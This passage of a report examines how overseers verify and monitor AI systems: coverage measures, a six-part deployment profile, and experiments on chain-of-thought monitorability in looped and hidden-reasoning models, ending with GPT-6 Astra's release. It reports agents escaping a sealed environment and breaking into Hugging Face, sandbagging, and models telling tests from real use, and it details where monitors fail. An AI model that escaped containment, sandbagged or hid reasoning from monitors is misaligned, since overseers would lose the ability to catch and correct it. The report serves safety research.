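where k is the same constant for all of them. A system with perfect certainty would have to be narrow, and a broad one would have to make some errors. He contrasts Coq, a proof assistant that certifies programs within a strict formal language, with AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that attempts a wide range of programming problems and needs tests or human review to catch its mistakes.

The examples are persuasive, but the formula isn't ready for use. Nobody has proved it, and Floridi himself suspects that it is an empirical regularity. He puts k below 1, while Kolmogorov complexity comes in whole bits, so even Coq would seem to have too much scope to be perfectly certain. The measure of scope is also doubtful, because a very short program can generate every possible text, so the broadest domain has a tiny complexity. And because C depends on the single worst input, the conjecture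 doesn't limit statistical assurance. A system that always fails on one strange request in a billion has a certainty of zero but may still be dependable in ordinary use. Two of Floridi's suggestions don't need the formula. Engineers can put a small verified core inside a broader, less certain system, and evaluators can report coverage and confidence as a pair instead of a single score.

### Six questions about a deployment

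Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that regulators needn't understand a model's internals before they authorise its use. Societies let surgeons operate without a theory of how their minds work, relying instead on exams, supervision, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. The Verification Coverage profile records whether equivalent safeguards are in place for one deployment, meaning a particular use of a system with a named responsible party.

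Suppose the web shop lets its assistant repair the checkout while the programmer approves each edit. With invented details, its profile might look like this:

| Component | What has to be in place | In the web shop | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain Coverage | Real use stays inside the authorised domain | 97% of requests concern the checkout | 1 |
| Verifier Strength | Someone or something can check the outputs, and the checks stay accurate as the model approaches the overseer's ability | Price tests, and a programmer who understands every edit | 1 |
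| Monitoring Maturity | A statistically valid plan detects failures and drift after release | A nightly audit of a random sample of charges | 1 |
| Accountability Clarity | A named party is responsible | The shop's owner | 1 |
| Contestability | People affected can obtain reasons and appeal | Customers can dispute a charge, and the shop tracks response times and outcomes | 1 |
| Revocation Readiness | Stated triggers, a named decision-maker and a known time to act | Nothing written down | 0 |

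Konrad and colleagues take the minimum of the six values rather than the average, because the components can't stand in for one another. Excellent monitoring, for example, is of little use if nobody has the authority to act on an alarm. With five passes out of six, the equal-weight average is 5/6, or 0.83, but the minimum is 0, so the shop may not use the assistant until somebody has written down when and how to withdraw it. They allow evaluators to publish a weighted average beside the profile, but never in its place. Even six passes only mean that the responsible institution may consider the deployment.

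The minimum rule is stricter than current practice. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found a prospective study for surveillance after release in only 62, or 9%. They argue that under their rule, a device without a surveillance plan would not be authorised. They see this as a gap in medical regulation and are probably right, but a rule that most approved devices would fail will be hard to introduce.

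The profile also records yes-or-no answers where most of the evidence is a matter of degree. Konrad and colleagues suggest measuring Domain Coverage by the share of logged requests that fall within the declared scope, but they set no cut-off, so an evaluator has to decide whether 97% is a pass. Once everything passes, the profile looks the same for a deployment that barely qualifies and one that qualifies by a wide margin. Konrad and colleagues present the profile as a reporting standard and don't claim to have validated it as a score.

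### What a move up does to the profile

Konrad and colleagues wrote the profile for deployments, but it can naturally be extended to judge a change of reasoning regime, because they tie permission to a specific use and not to a model in general. They cite a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to find the correct solution to one beyond the AI's ability. If the system behind an approved use starts to reason differently, it may do better at some parts of the job and worse at others, so the old answers in the profile may no longer hold. The extension can't cover permission to train, because there is no deployment to describe at that point.

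Suppose the shop writes its missing revocation plan, passes all six components, and then replaces the assistant with a looped one that works through the night. Verifier Strength is the component most at risk. The programmer used to read edits of a few lines alongside the assistant's written reasoning, but now she finds changes to forty files and a short summary in the morning. The tests still run, but they cover prices, and most of the new work is in parts of the checkout that only her reading covered. The component fails because the assistant now produces more than she and the tests can check, though neither has got worse.

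The definition of Verifier Strength allows for this. As evidence, Konrad and colleagues ask for curves that show how an evaluator's accuracy changes with the gap in capability between the model and its overseer. Moving to more powerful reasoning changes that gap, so a pass from before the move doesn't carry over. They also cite work in which training on human feedback made wrong answers to difficult questions and programming tasks more convincing to human evaluators. The programmer could therefore become less accurate while feeling just as sure.

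Tests may also become less reliable, because a system that recognises a test could behave differently in it. In one experiment that Konrad and colleagues cite, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 0.83 at telling records of tests from records of real use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92.

Other components can fail for more ordinary reasons. Monitoring Maturity suffers if the monitor relied on a chain of thought that has become shorter. Domain Coverage falls if staff start giving a more capable assistant jobs outside the checkout. Revocation Readiness depends on how quickly someone can act, and a decision-maker who could stop a five-minute edit may be asleep during an eight-hour run. Accountability Clarity usually survives because the same owner is still responsible. Contestability also survives in this case because the shop can explain a disputed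 charge by recalculating it.

None of the six components requires readable reasoning. Konrad and colleagues argue that an opaque system can be fit for a narrow use if others can check what it produces. They cite a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well a model's internal representations detected hazards and how well its answers reflected them. Seeing that a model has detected a hazard therefore doesn't guarantee that its answer will reflect it. But they concede that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims. Output checks are weakest at detecting such aims. Price tests, for example, would miss the copied customer list. A full profile therefore can't replace separate evidence on monitorability.

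### Three quantities that share a name

People use "coverage" for at least three quantities. One is the share of a system's activity that a check examines. Another is the share of faults the check catches in the activity it examines. A third is the share of possible situations that tests included before release. A developer who reports "95% coverage" may mean any of them.

Multiplying the share of activity seen by the share of faults caught there gives an estimate of the share of all faults the check will catch. This is the closest of these figures to verification coverage. Here are invented figures for the web shop, where the programmer improves her logging at the same time as she installs the looped assistant:

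| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activity the check sees | 80% | 95% |
| Share of faults it catches there | 90% | 40% |
| Share of all faults caught | 72% | 38% |
| Faults missed out of every 100 | 28 | 62 |

A report that gave only the share of activity seen would show an improvement from 80% to 95%, although the check now misses 62 of every hundred mistakes, up from 28. The new assistant may make fewer mistakes, but it would have to make about 55% fewer to leave the customers no worse off. It would then make 45 mistakes for every hundred the old one made, and the check would miss about 28 of them, as before.

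The multiplication assumes that faults are spread evenly over the activity. If half of them had occurred in the 20% that the old check never saw, the check would have caught 45% of all faults instead of 72%. Activity often goes unseen for a reason, perhaps because it is new or nobody has connected it. A monitor also has to be switched on, and some of OpenAI's monitoring was not running in July 2026 when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

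The share of situations tested doesn't belong in this product, because it measures how thorough the tests were, not how the check performs in use. The tests need to cover the situations the system will encounter, and the share doesn't show whether they do. If the shop has 20 discounts that can each be on or off, there are 2²⁰, or just over a million, combinations, and a suite of 10,000 tests covers fewer than 1% of them. This may be fine if nearly every order has one discount or none, because 21 well-chosen tests would then cover almost everything customers do. A suite could also cover 99% of the combinations and miss the one that a customer exploits.

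### A perfect score on the wrong games

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) measured how far a world model's test results can diverge from its performance in use. A language model writes the rules of a game as a program, and a planner uses the program to look ahead and choose moves. The usual test compares the program with the real game in a sample of random play, and the program passes if the two agree on every move.

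One of the games resembles chess on a five-by-five board. If both generals survive to the limit of 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decides about 2.5% of random games but roughly half of those between competent players. If a rule appears in a fraction r of random games, the probability that a sample of N random games misses it is (1 − r)^N. For this rule and 40 games, that is 0.9747⁴⁰, or about 36%.

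Aguilar Martín wrote a program that omits the rule and had a planner play 2,400 games with it against an opponent that knew the rule. The program was right about at least 98% of the positions the planner considered, but the planner scored only 40.4%, counting draws as half. When both sides had the full rules, it scored 49.5%. GPT-5.4-mini then wrote 20 programs from the incomplete rules. Nine passed the test, each because the rule happened not to appear in its sample. With these nine, the planner scored 34.5%.

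Finding the error did not lead to a repair. In a further trial with GPT-5.4 models, all 12 programs still lacked the rule even when the feedback showed the expected result beside the program's wrong one. All 20 programs passed when the written instructions included the rule.

The same paper also proves when random tests are enough. In a card game, the program has to work out which hidden cards a player could be facing. Let b be the largest number of choices a player ever has, d the greatest number of moves needed to reach any situation, p the smallest probability of a relevant deal, and M the number of distinguishable situations. A test will very probably visit every situation if the number of random games is somewhat larger than

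b^d × (log M) / p.

A faulty program can't pass such a test, provided the test notices every error in the situations it visits.

Kuhn poker, a tiny game with three cards, has 12 situations, and the rarest comes up in 8.3% of random games. The theory requires 66 games, and the test used 80, which leaves at most a 0.28% chance of missing a situation. Leduc poker has 576 situations and would need about 27,000 games, but the test used 8,000, too few for the bound to certify the whole game. For the 146 situations that a competent planner visited in 200 games, the chance of missing any was at most 2.7%. Poker is a favourable case because good players fold or call with weak hands instead of raising repeatedly, so they rarely reach situations that random players don't.

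Beacon, a game that Aguilar Martín built by hand, has the opposite structure. Each of two players has a hidden type, 0 or 1. On every turn, the player's own type determines which of two actions is safe, and the other action loses immediately. After eight turns each, the players guess each other's type, which they can work out from the moves. Competent players always reach this guessing stage, while two players choosing at random reach it once in 65,536 games.

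The faulty program for Beacon gets the opponent's type wrong in the final round and is correct everywhere else. It passed all 8,156 checks in 2,000 random games, but then lost all 1,200 games it played. When the correct program played against itself, every game was a draw. Aguilar Martín then replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a competent planner that knew the true rules. This time the faulty program failed 4 of 8,190 checks, and the test rejected it.

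Beacon is artificial, and it shows that such a gap can exist but not how common gaps are in real software. It also shows why an old coverage figure may no longer hold after a system moves to more powerful reasoning. A system that reasons better is likely to reach situations that a weaker one never got to, as competent players do in Beacon. Longer tasks require more random tests because of the exponent in the formula. With two choices per step, ten more steps can multiply the number needed by 1,024.

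### Which rules a program can check

To measure how many rules the checks cover, developers must first decide which rules a program can check. A program can check "refund within three days" by comparing two dates, but "refund if the complaint is reasonable" needs judgement. A busy system has far too many rules for people to sort by hand, so developers are tempted to ask a language model to sort them.

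*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether models can do this sorting. It broke rules from six sources into 832 separate conditions. The sources included the EU AI Act, guidance from the US brokerage regulator FINRA, and the rules of a credit agent already in use. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 each labelled every condition as either checkable by a fixed procedure or a matter of judgement. Repeating the task with varied instructions and wording produced about 22,000 labels in total.

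On clear cases the models agreed almost perfectly, with kappa values of 0.92 to 0.99. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. On the 231 conditions from the AI Act and FINRA, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. GPT-4o classified 41 of them as checkable, while Llama classified 145 that way. More detailed instructions made the models agree more often, but the new consensus they produced was right only 57.7% of the time, compared with 88.8% for consensus reached without them.

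The credit agent's 73 conditions gave a more worrying result, because all four models erred in the same direction. Of the 24 conditions that needed judgement, GPT-4o labelled 71% as checkable by a program, Sonnet 62%, Llama 46% and Opus 29%. All four agreed that 41 conditions were checkable, but seven of those were not. A developer who relied on their agreement would report that a program could check 56% of the conditions, when only 34 of the 41 labels, covering 47% of the conditions, were right. The seven errors would stay hidden, because nobody sends a condition to a human judge once the system has recorded it as checked.

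Rhodes also tried a stricter procedure in which a model writes a check that then has to pass several tests. The check may use only records that the agent can't write, and it must respond to changes in those records but give the same verdict when someone only rewords them. One of the credit agent's rules forbids it to record a customer's consent without having obtained it. The agent fills in the consent field itself, so looking up that field would only confirm the agent's own account. As with the logs that Li and colleagues discuss, the evidence has to come from a source the agent can't write to. The procedure accepted 20 conditions and was wrong about three, so it was right 85% of the time, against 83% for the unanimous models, which accepted twice as many.

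The sample of agent rules is small and comes from one system, so the percentages are rough. For the AI Act and FINRA, the "correct" labels also came from a language model, though the disagreement persisted on 53 FINRA rules that a person had sorted. The four models are old by the standards of late 2026. A newer reasoning model that Rhodes added did worse. It wrongly labelled as checkable 92% of the agent conditions that needed judgement.

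### Whether permission should follow coverage

Low coverage is a good reason to refuse a move. If the checks catch only 38% of faults, the web shop shouldn't run its looped assistant unsupervised on the live checkout, however well it scores on benchmarks. High coverage is weaker evidence for allowing a move, because it depends on which tests someone chose.

The programmer can't count the faults her check misses, so she has to estimate its catch rate by planting faults herself. Before the move, she planted 50 and the check caught 45, or 90%. If she plants the same 50 after the move, the check will catch 45 again. Since 95% of the activity is now in view, the shop will record coverage of 85.5%. But the looped assistant makes subtler mistakes, and the check catches only 20 of 50 faults of that kind, so real coverage is 38%. Recorded coverage rises from 72% to 85.5% while real coverage falls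 by almost half. A rule that based permission on recorded coverage would approve this move and reward developers for keeping their tests easy.

An outside evaluator should therefore choose the planted faults after studying how the new regime fails. Some of the test cases should come from runs by a system as capable as the one under review, as Beacon's single competent game did. Even a statistical bound on the failure rate holds only for the kind of cases the testers sampled. The runs must take place in a sealed environment, so the evaluator can measure coverage only after a limited trial, before anyone decides on live access. A developer can also raise coverage by narrowing what the system may do, which is a legitimate way to earn permission if the permission is equally narrow.

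These remedies depend on someone being able to recognise a fault. Aguilar Martín could expose Beacon's error with one game because the true rules gave the right answer. Anyone can also check a price by recomputing it, however the assistant reasoned. Reviewers have no such reference for deciding whether a redesign of the whole payment system is safe. If the assistant understands the design better than they do, they can plant only the faults they can think of, and their measured catch rate will overstate how many faults they catch. Verifier Strength then fails for the redesign, and under the minimum rule the assistant may not carry it out unsupervised. The shop could still allow the new regime for price repairs, as long as the assistant can reach nothing else.

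## Experiments on readable and hidden reasoning

Opaque serial depth does not measure whether an overseer would miss anything. Several groups have tested this by showing one model's reasoning to a second model, the monitor, and counting what the monitor gets right. Most of these experiments are small, and their findings conflict in places, though less than the headline results suggest.

### Scoring a monitor

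OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) scores how well a monitor predicts chosen properties of a model's behaviour. Each score applies to a particular monitor and model together, and it rises if the monitor is cleverer or the model's reasoning is easier to follow. The suite has 13 evaluations of three kinds, with 24 task environments. Intervention evaluations change one thing in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can find out why the answer changed. Process evaluations use problems with only a few valid solutions, which experts list beforehand, and test whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. Outcome-property evaluations test whether the monitor can predict behaviour that testers can establish independently, such as cheating on a coding task.

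*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the score, called g-mean², as sensitivity (the share of real cases the monitor flags) times specificity (the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag). A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

In an intervention evaluation, nobody can tell from a single run whether the hint changed the answer, so OpenAI compares rates across many runs. Suppose the web-shop assistant blames the tax code in 20% of runs without a hint, and in 60% of runs when the fault report includes the remark "I think it's the tax code". The remark then accounts for at least 40 of every 60 tax-code answers in the runs that include it, or two thirds. If the monitor detects the remark's influence in half of all those tax-code answers, its sensitivity is 0.5 divided by 0.67, or 0.75. If it also correctly finds no influence in 90% of the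 runs that the remark didn't affect, its score is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68.

Chance can badly distort these scores when the effect is small. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from OpenAI's own tests for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Late in a training run, the model nearly stopped sandbagging, and the score fell because it now depended on ordinary wrong answers that resembled sandbagging by chance. A reviewer who took the fall at face value would have mistaken better behavior for a loss of monitorability. The team now makes 30 runs with each intervention and 30 without, uses 60% of them to decide whether the effect is real (it must exceed 1.96 standard errors), and calculates the score from the rest. If fewer than 10% of problems pass this test, the team reports no score, which happens from about step 600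 of that training run.

### Longer reasoning and smaller models

OpenAI found that models which think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. So the most common way of making reasoning more powerful in recent years, moving from short answers to long written reasoning, seems to have helped overseers. One exception was Scruples, a test of whether reasoning about pleasing the user is visible, where monitorability was very low.

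Monitoring also improved when OpenAI asked four of its reasoning models follow-up questions, such as whether the hint had mattered, with their earlier reasoning still in view. The improvement was larger at low reasoning effort. Most of it came from the reasoning the models wrote before answering the follow-up questions, rather than from the answers. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. To test whether this makes larger models harder to monitor, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned a factor of about a hundred, gave them all the same reinforcement learning on maths, science and coding, and ran each at many effort settings. It then compared models at settings where they had similar capability. A smaller model at high effort could come close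 to a larger one at low effort, and its reasoning was easier to monitor.

Choosing the smaller model requires additional computation and still leaves a small loss of capability, and OpenAI calls both the monitorability tax. The programmer might, for example, run a smaller assistant that writes three pages of reasoning about the discount code where the larger one would write half a page. She would pay for more tokens and probably wait longer, a delay that OpenAI leaves out of its comparison, and the assistant might fix slightly fewer faults.

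What one gives up by using a smaller model at higher effort depends on the models and settings compared, so these results don't give a general figure. OpenAI also trained each size only once, and its medium-sized model was noticeably out of line with the others, which may just be variation between training runs. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the smaller model might lose more on unfamiliar work. Still, a certifier can use the comparison to ask why a smaller model at higher effort would not do, which is better than simply refusing.

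### When the steps are internal

A monitor that reads text has much less evidence when the reasoning steps are internal. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) measured what other kinds of monitor could recover. All their models start from Llama 3.2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. One version answers directly and another writes out its steps. Two more, CODI and SIM-CoT, replace the written steps with a short series of internal states, each fed back into the model as its next input. Both learned to do this from written reasoning, and in SIM-CoT's training each state also had to match one written step.

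The tasks were school maths problems and commonsense questions. Each prompt contained the correct answer, presented as the user's guess, and the monitor had to judge whether this hint had changed the model's answer. The researchers could check these judgements because they also ran every problem without the hint. The original models relied on hints to very different degrees, so the researchers first fine-tuned them all to use hints. Every model then scored above 90% when given one.

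Some monitors were language models trained to classify text. For CODI and SIM-CoT, this text could come from a logit lens, which converts an internal state into the words it most resembles. Other monitors were probes, small classifiers trained on the monitored model's internal numbers as it produced its answer. Results are in AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a random hint-driven answer higher than a random answer that was not hint-driven, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores on familiar data below are calculated from the scores on new data and the changes that Ferreira and colleagues report.

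| What the monitor reads | Maths, familiar data | Maths, new data | Questions, familiar data | Questions, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Internal numbers of the model that writes its steps | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI's hidden steps, converted to text | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI's internal numbers | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
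| SIM-CoT's internal numbers | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

On familiar maths problems, hiding the reasoning steps barely reduced the monitor's performance, provided it had access to the model's internals. On new commonsense questions, the probe for SIM-CoT performed close to chance, and the score of the probe for CODI fell by 0.17. The probe's score fell by only 0.05 for the model that writes out its steps. But it fell by only 0.06 for the model with neither written nor hidden reasoning, so the missing text can't fully explain the worse results for SIM-CoT and CODI.

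The written steps helped in maths mostly because the monitor could detect a mismatch between the working and the answer. When the hint had changed the answer, the answer contradicted the last calculated step 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. On commonsense questions, where almost any option can be plausibly argued for, the mismatch rates were 26% and 7%. When the researchers deliberately created mismatches by pairing hint-driven answers with reasoning from unrelated questions, the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

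These scores may overstate how well the monitors work. Since the hint was always correct, a positive case is one where the model is right with the hint and wrong without it, and a monitor can partly predict these cases by recognising questions the model finds hard. A text monitor for the model that answers directly had no reasoning to read, but still scored 0.87 on the new maths data. The commonsense half of the experiment also provides little evidence about hidden reasoning, because CODI's internal steps don't appear to have helped there. Without a hint, CODI got 66.4% of those questions right and the direct model got 68.3%. The internal steps clearly helped in maths, where direct answering got 25.5%, CODI 55.5% and written steps 61.9%.

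Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, found an extreme version of the same problem in a looped model with just 2.3 million parameters. Some prompts leaked information about the reward, and probes at every loop detected the leak perfectly. Probes on the input alone, before the model had processed it, did equally well, and a single yes-or-no feature recording whether the leak was present scored 0.99. The probes therefore didn't need the model's reasoning to detect the leak. A developer who offers probes as a replacement for readable text should have to run the same controls.

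### Adding loops to the same model

CODI and SIM-CoT have no recurrent depth. The closest test of loops is *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, by Han Wang, Ishwar Balappanawar and Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois. They used Ouro, a family of small looped models from ByteDance, because its number of loops can be changed without retraining. They ran the 1.4- and 2.6-billion-parameter versions at four loops (the default), six and eight.

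The test set had 865 questions in eight tasks. Each question included a cue that affected the right answer, and a monitor judged whether the written reasoning credited the cue. The scoring works like the sensitivity half of OpenAI's score and ignores false alarms. The experiments covered ordinary conditions and two stress tests designed to make monitoring harder.

In one stress test, increasing the loops from four to eight cut the smaller model's score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science, and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The other stress test showed similar declines. Scores based on the written reasoning stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks, which covered health, safety, general knowledge, preferences and legal judgments.

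With eight loops, twice its normal number, the model still solved about as many problems as before. It did not write less, and on several tasks it wrote more. Across the 32 combinations of task, model and stress test, the change in monitorability did not correlate significantly with the change in accuracy (−0.13) or in the length of the reasoning (0.25). In the examples the researchers read, the model at deeper settings more often treated the cue as a check on an answer it had already reached, or left the cue out.

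The size of the drops is uncertain. The study started with only 50 logic questions and ran each four times. It kept every question where the cue had a positive measured effect at all three loop settings. Guan and colleagues abandoned a similar rule because it lets noise through. Requiring the effect at all three settings removes some of that noise, but probably not all.

The same paper compared another looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Nanbeige passes text through its 22 layers twice. Under ordinary conditions it averaged 81.4%, while the others ranged from 67.2% to 76.9%. Under the stress test described above it scored 78.8%, near the top of a range from 66.2% to 79.3%. So a looped model can be at least as easy to monitor as its peers. This comparison is much less controlled than the one with Ouro, because the models differ in their training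 data and methods. The paper cites a September 2026 post by Nick Kuhn and two co-authors whose title reports the opposite result, that deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in one setting.

### Size, training or architecture

The two parts of the looped study are compatible. Doubling the loops in one model can make its reasoning less informative, while a model trained with two loops can still do well against models that other companies trained differently. The Ouro result also qualifies OpenAI's finding about length, because the text stayed as long as before but was less useful to the monitor. Longer text helps when it contains more of the reasoning, but it may not help if the model also does more computation between words. OpenAI gives the same explanation for why larger models are harder to monitor.

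The studies appear to disagree about size. In the Illinois comparison, the stress-test averages of three ordinary models from the Qwen3.5 family rise with size, from 69.4% with 2 billion parameters to 76.9% with 4 billion and 79.3% with 35 billion, whereas OpenAI found larger models harder to monitor. But only OpenAI compared models of equal capability. OpenAI suggests that a bigger model may make better use of its written steps when allowed to choose how long it reasons. Larger models are therefore not consistently easier or harder to monitor, and a certifier would need to know what the comparison held constant.

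Training method probably explains more. Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B are both unlooped and similar in size, but they score 11 points apart on the same stress test. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* compares models trained to reason with models trained mainly to follow instructions. When the prompt attributed an answer to a Stanford professor, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7% and the much larger Qwen 2.5 72B scored 43.9%. Reasoning models write more, which may explain part of that gap.

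Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have damaged monitorability so far. OpenAI tracked monitorability during two of its large training runs and saw it rise early, then change little. Two runs is a small sample, and OpenAI warns that much larger runs could turn out differently.

If training affects monitorability, developers can try to train for it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) sets three requirements for such training. It must improve even the least readable cases, preserve useful abilities, and not make the model better at concealing its reasoning while appearing open. The paper concedes that no training objective can guarantee the third. A high monitorability score is therefore weaker evidence if the model was trained for monitorability.

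### The dispute over faithfulness

Some researchers doubt that replacing written reasoning with loops would lose much, because the text may mostly be an account made up after the model has reached its answer. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and there is good evidence that many aren't. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. The feature changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned it. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating a chain of thought as an explanation of the model, and estimates that nearly a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought did so. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

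The usual reply is that a chain of thought needn't be complete to be useful. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR accepts that nobody should take everything in a chain of thought at face value, but asks whether it contains enough information for monitoring in practice. METR suggests treating it as a scratchpad that models use when a task needs memory or planning. Guan and colleagues give the example of a long multiplication in which the model never writes down that 2 × 2 = 4. The working is incomplete, and therefore not fully faithful, but anyone who knows that fact can follow it.

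METR gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. Its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) says that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice. In the earlier failures, the models could often have used the bias or hint without writing anything down. A post titled *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that Turpin's result rules out only the naive view that the question influences the answer solely through the text.

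Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) show in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that, contrary to what this reply suggested, a monitor cannot always rely on a model's written reasoning when the task is too hard to do without it. They tested four models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with up to 31 billion parameters, on diagnosing thyroid disease, diagnosing 48 other conditions, and guessing an athlete's Olympic sport from personal details. They counted written reasoning as necessary if a model forced to answer at once gave the target answer less than 1% of the time. Then they removed one detail from the prompt, such as the patient's sex, and measured how much less often the model reached the right answer across at least a thousand runs.

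With Qwen3-8B on the thyroid task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers that needed written reasoning. A note that the patient had a query about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never used either detail in its argument. A language model judged whether it did, and the researchers agreed with 93% to 95% of the judgments in a sample checked by hand.

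Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model's written reasoning was accurate and a detail such as the patient's sex affected the answer only at the end. They took reasoning written without the detail, found the point where the answer settled, added the detail there and recomputed the answer. This reproduced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query. Most of the influence must therefore have come in while the model was writing its reasoning, even though the text didn't show it.

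In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues had also tested cases that required written reasoning, and monitoring worked perfectly or almost perfectly in them. Bürger and colleagues reconcile the two results by distinguishing the reasoning a task needs from the reasoning an influence needs. A bias can nudge many steps that are mainly about something else, without needing a step of its own. They expect influences that need many consecutive steps of dedicated reasoning to show up in the text, and think the ones Emmons and colleagues tested were very likely of that sort. This explanation is still a hypothesis. Bürger and colleagues' own tests involved harmless behaviour, and their score, like the Illinois one, doesn't penalise false alarms.

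If they are right, the objection applies to only some risks. If the web-shop assistant decided refunds, its written reasoning might never reveal that customers with foreign names get fewer of them, and the programmer would have to compare outcomes across customers to find out. A plan to get into the payment system and copy the customer list takes several steps, so readable reasoning has a fair chance of exposing it. Long plans are also the reasoning that loops could most easily move out of the text. The evidence of unfaithfulness is therefore a good reason to add other checks, but not to treat readable text as worthless.

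### From small models to frontier systems

Experiments on small models are useful for showing that a problem can occur. Bürger and colleagues needed about 5,000 hours on specialised chips to show this for the problem they studied, and the models' small size is not a good reason to dismiss the result. But the result doesn't establish how often the problem occurs in a frontier model, since the rates already vary widely between tasks and between models of the same size.

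Reassuring results from small models deserve less weight, because a model that does little hidden reasoning gives tests little to detect. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) studied Huginn, a recurrent model with 3.5 billion parameters, and found that additional recurrence brought only marginal gains and fell well short of written reasoning. The Illinois team left Huginn out of its main tests because the model rarely made meaningful use of the cues. If a frontier developer builds a model that does substantial reasoning in its loops, the absence of a problem in Huginn or Nanbeige will be little evidence that the new model doesn't have it.

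Depth alone doesn't rule out comparing frontier systems with the Ouro experiment, which covered a doubling of depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* reports Pachocki's statement that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Yet OpenAI found a substantial fall in monitorability from its earlier models to Astra. Because Astra is also far more capable than those models, nobody outside the company can tell from the published comparison how much of the fall came from the loops.

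The success of probes may not carry over either. Probes require access to the model's internal numbers, which outside overseers of commercial systems seldom have. Ferreira and colleagues also leave open whether the signal their probes detected would remain after reinforcement learning, which frontier developers use heavily. The most informative experiment would train the same model twice, with and without loops, and give both versions the same reinforcement learning and monitoring tests. Only the developers can afford to run this experiment at frontier scale.

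## The release of GPT-6 Astra and what developers disclose

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it published monitoring results for the model, which reportedly uses loops, alongside results for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison can't isolate the effect of loops the way training one model with and without them could, because OpenAI had also changed how it trains its models. Astra is still the main real-world example of a developer finding that a new frontier model was harder to monitor and releasing it anyway.

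Two months earlier, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught them if it had been running. The company later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system, which raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in (Business Today, *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). The replay is good evidence that monitoring works when agents write down their incriminating reasoning, as these agents had, although OpenAI built the expanded system with hindsight.

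### What OpenAI confirmed about the design

The news that Astra uses recurrent depth came from the press. The technology publication The Information reported it a few days before the release, according to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026). Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers accused The Information of causing undue alarm. They said OpenAI had limited its use of looping so that people could still read the model's reasoning.

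That reply nearly confirms the report, though Davies and Bearman noted as late as October that OpenAI had not categorically confirmed it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, doesn't mention loops in its short section on data and training, and its section on monitoring refers only to "any architectural changes". Pachocki promised more details later. The number of loops, the layers they cover and the amount of written reasoning they replace remain unconfirmed.

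Some of the coverage also made the design sound more extreme than it is. Astra still writes a chain of thought, and OpenAI tested it at length. Kahn says that the only readable output of a looped transformer is its final answer, which may be true of some research models but is not true of Astra.

### What a monitor can still see

OpenAI describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra compared with previous models. It tested this with the intervention, process and outcome tests it introduced in 2025. It used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor and varied what the monitor could read.

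| What the monitor reads | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning only | Lower for most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | Lower for most lengths of output |

The last row matters most in practice, because OpenAI's production monitor reads everything.

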